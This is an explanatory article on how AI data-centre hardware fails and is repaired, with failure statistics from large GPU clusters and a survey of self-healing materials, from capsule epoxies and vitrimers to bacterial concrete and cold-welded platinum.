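# Self-Healing Materials and Repair Robots: How Far Could AI Hardware Maintain Itself?

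## How AI hardware fails and who repairs it today

Self-healing materials regain some of their lost strength, sealing or electrical conductivity after damage, without anyone replacing a part. Repair robots clean, patch, unplug and swap parts. Engineers developed both mainly for concrete, aircraft, pipes and factories, and for decades neither field had much to do with artificial intelligence. They are relevant to AI because it runs on machines that wear out. A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer loads it, and today people keep those computers working. If materials and robots took over the upkeep, the hardware could run longer without human help, though how much longer depends on what breaks and how often.

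The innermost layer of AI hardware is the chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor that does most of the arithmetic for AI. It holds tens of billions of transistors joined by copper wires far thinner than a hair. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the chip in the same package and hold the model's numbers while it runs. The package sits on a circuit board, and metal connectors join the board to the rest of the server. Data travels between servers through copper cable or optical fibre, and a plug-in module called a transceiver at each end of a fibre converts electrical signals to light and back. The outer layers are the cooling loop (fans, or pumps that push liquid past the chips), the power supplies, and the building with its transformers, chillers and backup generators. *HardwareDx* (2026), which describes software for planning data-centre repairs,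 counts over 100 field-replaceable parts in each machine, meaning parts designed to be swapped on site. Any of them could be the cause when a machine fails.

There are three ways to restore a function when something in this stack breaks. *Healing in place* restores the damaged part where it sits, as when a polymer closes its own crack. *Swapping a part* means replacing the broken unit with a working spare, which a person or a robotic gripper has to fit. *Making a new part* means manufacturing the spare, which for a GPU requires some of the most complicated factories in the world. Nearly all data-centre repair today is swapping, which works only as long as someone elsewhere keeps making parts. The smallest part a technician can swap depends on the layer. A drive slides out in seconds, but a bad memory stack can't be unsoldered on the data-centre floor, so the technician has to replace the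 whole GPU module. Operators also rely heavily on fault tolerance, which keeps a system running by using spares or routing around the broken part. This gives them more time to repair the part but doesn't fix it.

### How the parts wear out

Some of the slowest damage happens inside the chip. Electrons streaming through a copper wire knock against its atoms and, over years, push some of them downstream. Engineers call this electromigration. Where atoms leave, a void opens and the wire's resistance climbs until the wire breaks. Where they pile up, the bulge can touch a neighbouring wire and short it. James Black, an engineer at Motorola, published the standard formula for its pace in 1969:

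MTTF = A × j^(−n) × exp(E / kT)

MTTF is the wire's mean time to failure, A is a constant for its material and shape, j is the current density (current per unit of cross-section), and n is an exponent that experiments usually put between 1 and 2. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to hop to the next site, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With n = 2, doubling the current density cuts the wire's life to a quarter. Small changes in temperature also matter, because lifetime depends on it exponentially. With E at 0.9 electronvolts, a typical figure for copper, going from 85 °C to 95 °C shortens the wire's life by a little over half. Chip makers run samples very hot for some weeks, count the failures and use the formula to estimate how long the wires would last in normal use, so a claimed life of ten years is generally calculated rather than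 observed.

Transistors also age. A transistor is a switch with a very thin insulating layer under its control electrode. Years of applied voltage trap charge in that layer (bias temperature instability), and fast electrons damage it near one end (hot-carrier injection). Both effects make the transistor need more voltage to turn on and make it turn on later. Designers leave some timing margin for this, but once the margin runs out on the slowest path through a chip, the chip usually keeps running and starts giving wrong answers, often only in certain conditions at first. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of GPU faults in AI training, training workloads can also activate latent defects, present from the start, in marginal chips that would pass the factory's stress tests.

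Solder fails through repeated bending. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree of warming and a typical circuit board by about five times that, so every warm-up and cool-down shears the small balls of solder joining the chip to the board. Cracks start at the edges and grow. Under the Coffin–Manson relation, the rule usually used, the number of cycles to failure falls roughly with the square of the strain in each cycle, so halving the temperature swing allows about four times as many cycles. Solder therefore lasts longer under a chip that stays at a steady temperature than under one that keeps switching between work and idling, as chips often do in AI training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a language model, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power draw at the same moment, for instance when they all pause to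 save progress, with swings of tens of megawatts across the data centre.

Connectors can fail because they are dirty, corroded or loose. Makers plate contacts with gold because it resists corrosion, but Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, report from Microsoft's data centres that gold contacts are not immune. Pulling a transceiver out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in, which technicians call reseating, is "surprisingly effective", partly because it renews the contact and partly because it reboots the module. Dirt on the polished end of an optical fibre blocks or scatters light, and the exposed area is growing. A link of 800 gigabits a second uses eight fibres in one cable, and a technician has to inspect each of them. A GPU can also drop off the server's internal bus, so the rest of the machine can't find it. In the first version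 of *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, a study of the Delta supercomputer at the University of Illinois, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) say this error is often due to a loose connection or to contacts that failed after repeated heating and cooling.

Pumps and fans wear out like any other rotating machinery. Bearings lose their lubricant, seals harden and leak, and particles or corrosion products clog the narrow channels that carry coolant over a chip. These faults also shorten the chip's life. When a fan slows, for example, the chip runs hotter, and by Black's equation a hotter chip ages faster.

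### Permanent and intermittent faults

A snapped wire is a permanent fault. It shows up in every test, and the repair is obvious once a technician has found the broken part. Intermittent faults come and go with temperature, vibration or load. The standard example in a data centre is a flapping link, a network connection that alternates between working normally and losing packets. Hong and colleagues trace a good share of these to dirty fibre ends, where the effect of the dirt varies with humidity, heat and the position of the cable. Network software resends the lost data, so work that depends on the link slows down rather than stopping. Network repairs often take several attempts. They can also cause new faults, because a technician who pushes cables aside to reach one component may disturb a healthy link next to it.

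Chips that occasionally compute wrong results without raising an alarm, a problem called silent data corruption, are harder still to deal with. In a large training job the GPUs combine their results at every step, so a single bad number can spread to all of them. Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to figures compiled in *LLM-PRISM*. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, needed more than eight hours of stress testing, with the machines out of service, to find the GPUs behind one case. At Meta, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and the investigations took from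 several hours to several days.

A few bad machines seem to cause a large part of the trouble elsewhere too. The infrastructure company Lablup followed 63 servers containing 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs during a training campaign in late 2025. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that three of the servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a job. Some of these three had no confirmed defect but were slow, and one slow server holds up all the others. Fewer machines therefore need fixing than the number of incidents suggests, but a person or program has to identify them.

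### Repair time and availability

Engineers describe reliability with two averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long a machine runs before something stops it, and mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then stays out of use, waiting included. Together they give the share of time a machine is available:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Suppose a server fails once every 5,000 hours, or about every seven months. If a technician takes 48 hours to reach and fix it, its availability is 5,000 / 5,048, or 99.0%. If the repair takes one hour, the same hardware is available 99.98% of the time. If nobody ever repairs it, its long-run availability is zero, however reliable it was.

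Mean time between failures (MTBF) describes how often units fail across a fleet in service, not how long one unit will last. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) covers the hard drives of the storage company Backblaze, which recorded 13,224 failures in 882,851 drive-years over the three years to June 2026. That is 1.5% a year, or one failure per 67 drive-years, but no hard drive will spin for 67 years. The figure describes drives in their working years, because Backblaze keeps retiring old ones. Failure rates for most hardware follow a bathtub-shaped curve, high at first as weak units fail, then low and flat, then rising as parts wear out. *SIGMA* (2025) shows the early part of the curve on a cluster of newly introduced AI accelerators. Availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last, and the longest run of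 a large job before a failure went from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July. Better management software accounts for some of the improvement.

Scale also makes failures more frequent. If every part has the same mean time between failures (MTBF) and any failure stops the job, the job's MTBF is the part's MTBF divided by the number of parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for GPU clusters, cites the example of a network link with a mean time to failure of five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster with 100,000 such links, the first failure should come after about 26 minutes.

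In the later version of the Delta study, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) measured availability of 99.4% for individual servers with NVIDIA's A100 GPU and 99.3% for those with the newer H100, which is nine or ten minutes of downtime a day. They estimate that an operator would need about 5% more machines than a large job uses to offer it 99.9% availability. In one logged incident, an H100 hit a memory error at 2 a.m. that its error correction could not fix. The user's job died within seconds, and the server took no new work for 19 hours. The fix was to clear the server of other jobs and reset the GPU, which required no replacement part. Physical repairs usually take longer. According to Hong and colleagues, ordinary ones take days, while a minority of urgent ones are done in hours.

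### What large clusters record

The best-known public record is still that of Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes 78% of those stops to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, or about one every four hours. (Wan and colleagues give 2.78 hours between hardware failures for this run, but their figure counts all 466 interruptions, including 47 planned ones.) Engineers had to step in significantly only three times. Software handled the other stops by restarting the job from a saved copy, and more than 90% of the elapsed time was still useful training. It is hard to tell from these figures how much physical repair was done, because a server removed from the job can wait for a technician while training continues.

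For comparison, Salpekar and colleagues describe a later, recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The table lists the larger causes for both jobs, with shares calculated from the counts.

| Cause of interruption | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computing part) | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| HBM memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
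| PCIe device (parts on the server's internal bus) | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Silent data corruption or numerical error | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| All causes | 419 | 678 |

(The Llama 3 report prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs. Its counts do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the slip.)

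Interruptions per server have become rarer. The newer job had 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, while the Llama 3 figures work out to 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Memory is now the leading cause, and the computing part of the GPU has dropped from first to fourth. The Meta engineers credit this drop to fixes for particular failure modes and to "aggressive isolation of misbehaving GPUs". Isolation lowers the interruption count without making the chips more reliable, because a suspect GPU that has been removed from the job can no longer interrupt it. A bug in the drives' built-in software caused many of the drive failures by locking the drives into read-only mode.

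Memory errors are a problem outside Meta as well. On Delta, Cui and colleagues found that an H100 runs less than a third as long as an A100 between uncorrectable memory errors, and they suspect its larger memory (96 gigabytes against 40) is the reason. Other parts improved, and the H100s had no errors on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, during the months of measurement. That may not hold for other GPUs. NVLink errors were the most common kind on Lablup's B200s, accounting for five of 17 failures in 55 days, though 17 failures are too few to rank causes with confidence.

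The gains may not hold in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, a figure they call an estimate in one place and production data in another. At the per-GPU failure rate of their 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU cluster would have a failure only about every 50 minutes. So either each server fails more often at that size, or the two figures cover different events.

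Cooling problems rarely appear in the training logs, accounting for two of the 678 interruptions in the newer Meta job. A log of interrupted jobs can easily omit a worn pump that a technician replaces before anything overheats. Maintenance tickets cover a wider range of problems. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) sorts the tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs into 41% hardware, 13% facility or environment and 46% software.

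### A yearly fault rate per GPU

The Llama 3 counts give a usable first estimate of how often GPUs fail. The run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, or about 2,420 GPU-years. Faulty GPUs and HBM caused 220 interruptions in that time, which is nine a year for every 100 GPUs. Including the smaller GPU categories, such as on-chip memory and the control processor, raises the rate to 11.

The length of the record for the newer Meta job has to be inferred from the other figures. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 678 interruptions correspond to about 6,500 GPU-years, if the table and the average cover the same period. The 205 faults in GPU computing and HBM therefore give a rate of 3% a year. Some of the PCIe faults were GPUs reporting errors, and including all the PCIe faults would raise the rate to 5%.

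| Hardware | What counts as a fault | Per unit per year | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | GPU or HBM fault that stopped training | 9% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| GPU in Meta's newer job | the same | 3 to 5% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| B200 GPU | failure with a GPU error code (10 events) | 13% | Lablup |
| H100 memory | uncorrectable error (24 events) | 10% | Cui and colleagues |
| A100 memory | the same (34 events) | 3% | Cui and colleagues |
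| Hard drive | failed drive | 1.5% | *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* |

A fair range for the annual failure rate of a GPU with its memory is therefore 3% to 13%, and 9% is a reasonable single figure for hardware of the Llama 3 generation. Individual network parts fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches had a critical error or crashed. That is about 0.7% and 0.6% a year. IBM has reported higher hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those rates are the share of eight-GPU servers that fail, and every failure is a GPU failure, they equal 3% to 7.5% per GPU per year, which is within the range above.

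These rates count faults, which often leave the hardware usable. Modern GPUs have several mechanisms for surviving memory errors. NVIDIA lists error containment (ending only the program that touched the bad data), page offlining (closing off the affected stretch of memory) and row remapping (substituting a spare row of cells for the bad one). On Delta's H100s, such mechanisms handled 92% of the uncorrectable memory errors. The user's job still fails, so the event is logged as an interruption, but the GPU works again after a restart or a reset.

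The share of failures that go away when the training program restarts on the same hardware varies a lot between clusters. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study with 256 GPUs. Lablup's breakdown of error codes helps to explain the gap, because the share depends on the mix of errors. A contained memory error needs only a restart of the program, a fault on NVLink needs a reset of the GPU, and a GPU that has dropped off the bus needs a reboot of the whole server. Many apparent hardware failures have other causes. Of 62 cases of illegal memory access in ByteDance's largest jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 41 to the users' own code.

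Counts of parts actually replaced are scarcer. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports one from a year of running 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, a model NVIDIA introduced in 2017. Of 58 incidents, 50 needed no new hardware, typically only a restart of a service or server. The other eight required replacing five processors, two network cards and one GPU. One GPU in 128 is 0.8% a year, though with numbers this small, the count could easily have been zero or three. If the same share of faults (8 in 58) required a new part in the Llama 3 cluster, its 9% would fall to a little over 1%, but this estimate is weak because the two clusters had little in common. The share of GPUs that technicians must replace each year is probably between 1% and 9%, and the published counts do not narrow that range much further.

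The larger uncertainty is how failure rates change as hardware ages. The Llama 3 figures cover less than two months and Delta's H100 figures less than five, so they describe the early and middle parts of the bathtub curve. They miss the later rise in failures from electromigration, transistor ageing and solder fatigue, which take years to show. The old V100s are mildly encouraging, but they are a biased sample because they had already lasted long enough to be resold.

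### Who does the repairs

At a large data centre, monitoring software detects a fault and opens a ticket with the location and symptom. *HardwareDx* describes a system that tests whether a machine is healthy, then chooses the next repair based on what earlier visits have tried. A technician carries out the repair at the rack. For a bad network link, the technician normally starts with reseating and moves on to cleaning and replacement only if the fault returns. Other tickets require a new drive, memory module or cable, or pressing a power button. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, cites a figure that many workers spend 80% of their day walking the floor to troubleshoot and upgrade equipment. Electricians, cooling engineers, guards and cleaners look after the building.

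AI data centres employ few people for the money invested in them. According to a Data Centre Geeks analysis cited by ACS, an AI data centre usually employs 15 to 300 people, and a large, efficient site creates one permanent job for every US$33 million invested. Meta's US$50 billion Hyperion site in Louisiana should employ 7,500 people during construction and 1,000 permanently. The backers of a planned site in Queensland, where Anthropic is to be the main tenant, promise 1,400 direct operational jobs, but the Data Centre Geeks ratio would give about 700. Promised jobs help win political support, so the lower figure may be more reliable.

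These numbers are plausible given the fault rates. A site with 100,000 GPUs and nine faults a year per 100 of them would have about 25 GPU or memory faults a day, and software would clear some of those without a visit. A few dozen technicians per shift could handle the rest, along with the drives, cables and power supplies. But much of the labour that repair depends on is not on a site's payroll. At IBM, the vendor had to repair many of the hardware failures, using its own staff and stock of parts.

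## Polymers, composites, concrete and metals that close their own cracks

A part that closed its own cracks would need neither a technician nor a spare. Researchers have tried to make such parts mostly from plastics, which crack easily and whose chemistry is easy to adjust. *Self-Healing Polymers and Composites* (Blaiszik, Kramer and colleagues, 2010), a review from the University of Illinois group behind much of the early work, divides healing into three steps: damage triggers the process, material moves into the crack, and a chemical reaction bonds the two faces. Some plastics carry a healing agent in capsules, others carry it in channels, and a third group has no separate agent but relies on bonds in the plastic that can break and form again. Concrete can fill its cracks with minerals, and under very unusual conditions a crack in metal can weld itself shut.

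### Measuring the recovery

Healing efficiency is the healed value of a property divided by its original value. For strength the property is usually fracture toughness, K, which measures how strongly a material resists the growth of a crack it already has:

η = K(healed) / K(original)

Researchers measure healing efficiency by pulling a notched specimen until the crack advances, letting it heal, and pulling again. Many use a tapered specimen because its shape makes toughness depend only on the load at which the crack advances. If the crack first advances at 100 newtons and the healed crack advances at 75, the healing efficiency is 75%.

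Healing percentages from different groups are often not comparable. Some groups report recovery of toughness, K, while others report recovery of the energy needed to extend the crack, G. Since G = K²/E, where E is the stiffness, a 75% recovery of toughness is only a 56% recovery of energy. A damaged part also often keeps some of its strength, so Blaiszik and colleagues subtract the damaged value from both the healed and the original values before dividing. They describe an experiment in which Pang and Bond dented composite panels containing hollow glass fibres filled with resin and hardener. Dented panels that could not heal kept 75% of their bending strength, and the healing panels kept 93%. The healing efficiency was therefore (93 − 75) / (100 − 75), or 72%.

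### Capsules and channels

In 2001 Scott White and colleagues at Illinois produced the first epoxy that healed without outside help. According to Science News' *Scientists develop self-healing composites*, they mixed in grains of a catalyst and capsules, about 100 micrometres across, filled with liquid dicyclopentadiene. A growing crack breaks the capsules in its path, and the liquid seeps into the gap. When the liquid touches the catalyst, its molecules link into a solid that glues the crack's faces together. Full healing takes about 10 hours at room temperature. The first version recovered 75% of the original toughness, and later ones reached 93%.

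A broken capsule stays empty, so each spot can heal properly only once. Healing can also be too slow for parts that are loaded repeatedly, such as a fan blade or a robot's arm. In their review, Blaiszik and colleagues describe fatigue tests in which Brown and colleagues repeatedly loaded this epoxy. When each cycle stressed the crack to more than about 70% of the level that would break the specimen outright, the specimen failed before the liquid could set, and healing didn't extend its life unless the researchers paused for 10 hours. At 50 to 70%, the specimens lasted roughly two to three times as long as ordinary ones. Below 50%, the crack stopped. The researchers watched it for only seven days, although Blaiszik and colleagues call the result an infinite extension of fatigue life.

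Channels avoid the problem of empty capsules because a pump or reservoir can refill them. In 2007, Kathleen Toohey and colleagues, also at Illinois, built a version modelled on skin. A brittle epoxy coating containing the catalyst sat on a flexible base, and channels about 200 micrometres wide in the base held the liquid. A crack in the coating drew liquid up from the channels. The same crack healed up to seven times, with 38 to 70% of the toughness recovered. Healing then stopped, although plenty of liquid remained.

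The explanations for that limit differ slightly. The lead researcher said that "scar tissue", hardened polymer from earlier repairs, keeps the liquid from reaching the catalyst (University of Illinois, 2007). According to *Self-healing materials with interpenetrating microvascular networks*, a later paper on an improved design, the catalyst in the crack runs out. Both explanations could be true, and the remedy for either was to stop relying on catalyst in the coating. Toohey's group switched to a two-part epoxy, with resin in one set of channels and hardener in another, and reached 16 cycles. Hansen and colleagues then interwove the two networks so that the liquids mixed better, and reached more than 30 cycles.

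The methods above repair thin cracks. In a hole, the liquid tends to run out before it can harden. The University of Illinois' *Regenerating plastic grows back after damage* describes White's 2014 method for filling holes. Two parallel channels release different liquids, which mix into a gel that clings to the hole's edges. Pumps add more liquid until the gel spans the gap. The gel forms in about half a minute and hardens into a strong plastic over several hours. White's group reported that the repaired sheet absorbed 62% as much energy in an impact as the undamaged sheet.

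The group filled clean round holes up to 9 mm across in its first tests and later reached 11.2 mm, partly by coating the surface so that liquid would not spread over it. But the sheet had to lie flat. When it was tilted or upright, the liquids pooled at the bottom of the hole and blocked the channels, and the gel filled little or no more of the hole than an ordinary liquid did. Many panels on server racks and robots are upright.

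### Bonds that break and form again

Chen and colleagues took another approach in 2002, with a plastic held together by Diels–Alder bonds. These form when two chemical groups, in this case a furan and a maleimide, join into a ring. These bonds are weaker than the others in the plastic, so a crack tends to break them and leave furans and maleimides on its faces. Heating the plastic opens more rings and lets the molecules move. As it cools, the groups join again, some of them across the crack. This uses up no healing agent, so in principle the same spot can heal many times.

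It does need an oven and a clamp. Chen and colleagues held the broken halves together at 150 °C for two hours and recovered 50 to 57% of the original strength. Most of the loss came from the halves not fitting back together precisely. They then drilled a hole ahead of the crack, which kept it from splitting the specimen completely and kept the faces aligned. With this change and a modified plastic, 30 minutes at 115 °C restored about 80%. Plaisted and Nemat-Nasser repeatedly achieved close to full recovery from small, stable cracks in the same modified plastic. Park and colleagues used a related plastic in a carbon-fibre composite and heated it without an oven by passing a current through the fibres. One minute at 150 °C recovered more than 90% of the fracture energy in each of three cycles.

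Vitrimers, which Ludwik Leibler's group in Paris introduced in 2011, are polymers whose chains are linked by bonds that can rearrange. The links in an ordinary epoxy are permanent, so it eventually chars when heated instead of melting. In a vitrimer, a bond between two chains breaks only as a new one forms with a neighbouring chain, so the number of links stays constant while their arrangement changes. When heat makes this exchange fast enough, the material flows slowly, like softened glass, and two surfaces pressed together bond. This typically takes minutes to hours at 100 to 200 °C. The same property lets manufacturers reshape and recycle vitrimers. The drawback is creep, because a part under load slowly deforms when it is warm enough to heal.

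Some soft materials heal without heat. Cordier and colleagues made a rubber whose molecules are held together by hydrogen bonds, which are weak enough to re-form at room temperature. After they cut it with a razor blade and pressed the pieces together for 15 minutes, it could stretch by 200% before failing, compared with 500% for the uncut rubber. Bonds this weak make a soft material that may be acceptable in a seal or a robot's skin but would be useless in a bracket.

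### A laminate that healed a thousand times

The longest series of healing cycles so far comes from North Carolina State University, where Turicek, Phillips and colleagues (2026, *Self-healing for the long haul*) worked on glass-fibre laminate, a material made of sheets of woven fibre in epoxy. Laminates tend to fail by delamination, where the sheets peel apart inside the part with no visible damage on the surface. The researchers 3D-printed thin lines of a tough plastic called EMAA onto the fibre, covering 24% of the area, and built in two electric heating sheets. When the layers peel apart, the crack runs through the EMAA and leaves some on both faces. The heaters then melt it. Chemical reactions during manufacture leave tiny pockets of water in the EMAA, which turn to steam and push the molten plastic into the crack. The plastic sets as it cools and rejoins the layers.

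In each test cycle, a machine pulled the layers apart until the crack had grown by 50 mm, closed them again, heated the piece to 130 °C for 15 minutes and let it cool for half an hour. The epoxy softens at about 140 °C, so the laminate stayed stiff throughout. Each cycle took about an hour, and 1,000 cycles took around 40 days. The same group had previously needed a month to do 100 by hand.

The headline percentages (a peak of 230%, falling to 60% by the end) compare the healed laminate with a plain one without EMAA. When new, the EMAA laminate is about three times as hard to split as the plain one, so it can lose most of its original resistance and still match the plain laminate. The table compares the healed laminate with both the plain laminate and the new EMAA laminate. The paper gives the energies for the new laminate, the plain laminate and the first heal, and the rest are calculated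 from its percentages.

| Point in the test | Energy to split the layers (J/m²) | Compared with a plain laminate | Compared with its own original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,333 | 310% | 100% |
| After the first heal | 760 | 175% | 57% |
| Peak, at cycle 7 | 990 | 230% | 74% |
| Cycle 100 | 770 | 180% | 58% |
| Cycle 505 | 430 | 100% | 32% |
| Cycle 1,000 | 260 | 60% | 19% |

By the usual definition of healing efficiency, the first heal recovered 57% of the energy. This corresponds to about 75% of the toughness, the same as for White's capsules in 2001. The advance is in how many times the material can heal. The same group had set the previous record for a fibre composite, 100 cycles, and almost everyone else had stopped at five or ten.

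Healing becomes less effective for two reasons. Glass fibres break each time the layers separate, and the fragments collect in the EMAA, between the surfaces that should bond. The reactions that bond EMAA to the epoxy also diminish. By the last cycle the specimen had turned brown, probably because heat and air had oxidised the epoxy.

Turicek and colleagues calculate that the laminate could last 125 to 500 years. Healing keeps it at least as tough as a plain laminate for about 500 cycles, which is 125 years at four heals a year or 500 years at one. But the specimens aged for only 40 days, and nobody knows how a century of moisture, sunlight and vibration would affect the epoxy or the heaters. The estimate also covers only one kind of damage. *Self-healing materials could make automobile parts last over 100 years* (Chua, 2026) goes too far in applying it to whole car and aircraft parts, which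 also fail when fibres break or the epoxy between them cracks. Turicek and colleagues leave those failures for later work.

A curve fitted to the data suggests that recovery will level off at about 44% of a plain laminate's resistance and stay above that for a million cycles. I would not put much weight on this projection, because the group thought recovery had reached a plateau after its 100-cycle test, and the longer test then showed a steady decline. The decline slowed from about 0.2 percentage points a cycle between cycles 100 and 505 to 0.08 between 505 and 1,000. But the paper reports a decline of roughly 0.1% a cycle over the last hundred cycles, so there was little sign of levelling off at the end. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Jason Patrick, holds a patent on the material and founded Structeryx, which has licensed it.

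Healing in this laminate isn't autonomic, because something outside the material has to detect the damage and switch on the heaters. Heating takes little electricity. The test piece, 25 mm wide and 140 mm long, drew 12 watts for 15 minutes, or a little under one kilowatt-hour per square metre. Finding the damage is harder, although an operator could skip that step and heat every part on a schedule, as the lifetime estimate assumes. The crack faces also have to touch, and in the laboratory the test machine brought them together.

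### Concrete that fills its cracks

Concrete cracks as it dries and as loads and temperatures change. Fine cracks seldom weaken it much at first, but they let in water and salt, which rust the steel bars inside. The rust takes up more room than the steel did and splits the concrete further. The main purpose of healing in concrete is therefore to keep water out.

Ordinary concrete can close cracks of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 mm by itself if it gets enough water. Some grains of cement never reacted when the concrete set, and water entering a crack makes them react and swell. Dissolved calcium also combines with carbon dioxide to form calcium carbonate, the mineral in limestone, which helps fill the crack.

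Henk Jonkers at Delft University of Technology used bacteria to close wider cracks in concrete. The bacteria tolerate concrete's strong alkalinity and are added as dormant spores in porous clay pellets, with calcium lactate as food. A crack breaks the pellets, and the water and oxygen that enter revive the spores. As the bacteria digest the lactate, calcium carbonate builds up on the crack walls. In tests published in 2011, Virginie Wiktor and Jonkers kept cracked samples under water for 100 days. Cracks up to 0.46 mm wide closed in the bacterial concrete, compared with up to 0.18 mm in ordinary concrete.

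A purely mineral version may be much older. Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues argued in 2023 that the white lumps of lime in Roman concrete, which engineers had taken for signs of careless mixing, acted as a store of calcium. When they cracked concrete made with similar lumps, water stopped flowing through cracks about half a millimetre wide within two weeks. Lime and lactate both run out, so a crack that keeps reopening will eventually stay open. The filling seals the crack and protects the steel, but it is brittle and adds little strength if the concrete is being pulled apart.

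### A crack in platinum that welded shut

Metals matter more for moving machinery. Until recently, engineers assumed that cracks in metal could only grow. Fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loading, causes up to 90% of structural failures in service, according to *Autonomous healing of fatigue cracks via cold welding* (Barr, Duong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories and Texas A&M University, were studying how fatigue cracks grow when they saw one get shorter.

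Researchers pulled on a strip of platinum foil 200 times a second inside an electron microscope, which filmed it. The foil was 40 to 50 nanometres thick and nanocrystalline, meaning that its crystals, or grains, were only tens of nanometres across. *Fatigue-crack Healing in Pure Nanocrystalline Pt Enabled by Boundary Evolution* (Barr, Duong and colleagues, 2022), an earlier set of slides on the experiment, shows a crack growing, stopping at the boundary between two grains, changing direction and then closing, somewhere between 604,000 and 684,000 cycles. StatNano (2023) reports that about 18 nanometres of the crack fused and left no trace. As the pulling continued, the crack opened again along a different path.

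The explanation is cold welding. If two clean surfaces of the same metal touch, their atoms can bond as they do inside the metal, without heat. A film of oxide or dirt normally prevents this, but platinum resists oxidation, and there was very little oxygen in the vacuum of the microscope.

The reason the faces touched at all was less obvious, because the foil was always under tension and the load never fell below about three quarters of its peak. In the team's computer model, a nearby grain boundary shifts under the load and squeezes the metal around the crack, even though the foil as a whole is being stretched. The boundary had to be slightly irregular for this to work. When the researchers modeled a perfect boundary instead, it stayed put and the crack healed later.

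The slides list ten features that might have made the event a fluke. For instance, the foil was extremely thin, the crack crossed only a few grains and was growing very slowly, and the electron beam may have warmed the metal. But the team had seen something similar in nanocrystalline copper, and concluded that healing is "not uncommon" in such metals under these conditions. Brad Boyce, who led the work at Sandia, says in *'Stunning' discovery* (2023) that the team does not know whether it also happens in ordinary metal in air. STLE's *Self-healing of metals* reports that he planned to test steel, and notes that most metals grow an oxide coat in air. Allison Gasparini, writing for the American Physical Society, says the team would also need to test larger pieces.

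Even if the metal also healed in air, it would have to heal much longer cracks to repair machinery. A crack that an inspector could find in a pump shaft is perhaps a millimetre long, more than 50,000 times the length that healed. The copper wires in a chip are closer in size to the healed crack and are sealed from the air, but electromigration leaves voids by carrying atoms away, and cold welding can't replace them.

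### What the mechanisms have in common

The table collects the best-documented result for each mechanism. The figures for vitrimers are typical ranges, because there are many formulations.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Temperature and time | Largest damage healed | Repeats at one spot | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsules in epoxy | The crack | Room temperature, about 10 hours | Cracks up to about 0.1 mm wide | 1 | 75 to 93% of toughness |
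| Channels, one liquid and a catalyst | The crack | Around room temperature, hours to days | Cracks through a thin coating | 7 | 38 to 70% of toughness |
| Channels, two-part epoxy | The crack | Around room temperature, hours to days | Cracks through a thin coating | 16, later over 30 | Up to 89 to 100% of toughness |
| Channels, gel that hardens | The damage, then pumps | Room temperature, hours | Round hole 11.2 mm across | More than one in principle | 62% of impact energy |
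| Diels–Alder bonds | Outside heat and a clamp | 150 °C for 2 hours, later 115 °C for 30 minutes | Cracks whose faces fit together | Several | 50 to 57%, later about 80% |
| Vitrimers | Outside heat and pressure | Usually 100 to 200 °C, minutes to hours | Cracks whose faces fit together | Several | Varies, often most of the strength |
| EMAA in a laminate | Built-in heaters | 130 °C for 15 minutes | Layers split over 50 mm | 1,000 | 57% of energy at first, 19% at the end |
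| Bacteria in concrete | Water and oxygen | Outdoor temperatures, weeks to months | Cracks 0.46 mm wide | Few, until the food runs out | Watertightness, little strength |
| Cold welding in platinum | Repeated loading, in vacuum | Minutes, no added heat | 18 nanometres of crack | Seen once, then reopened | No visible trace, strength not measured |

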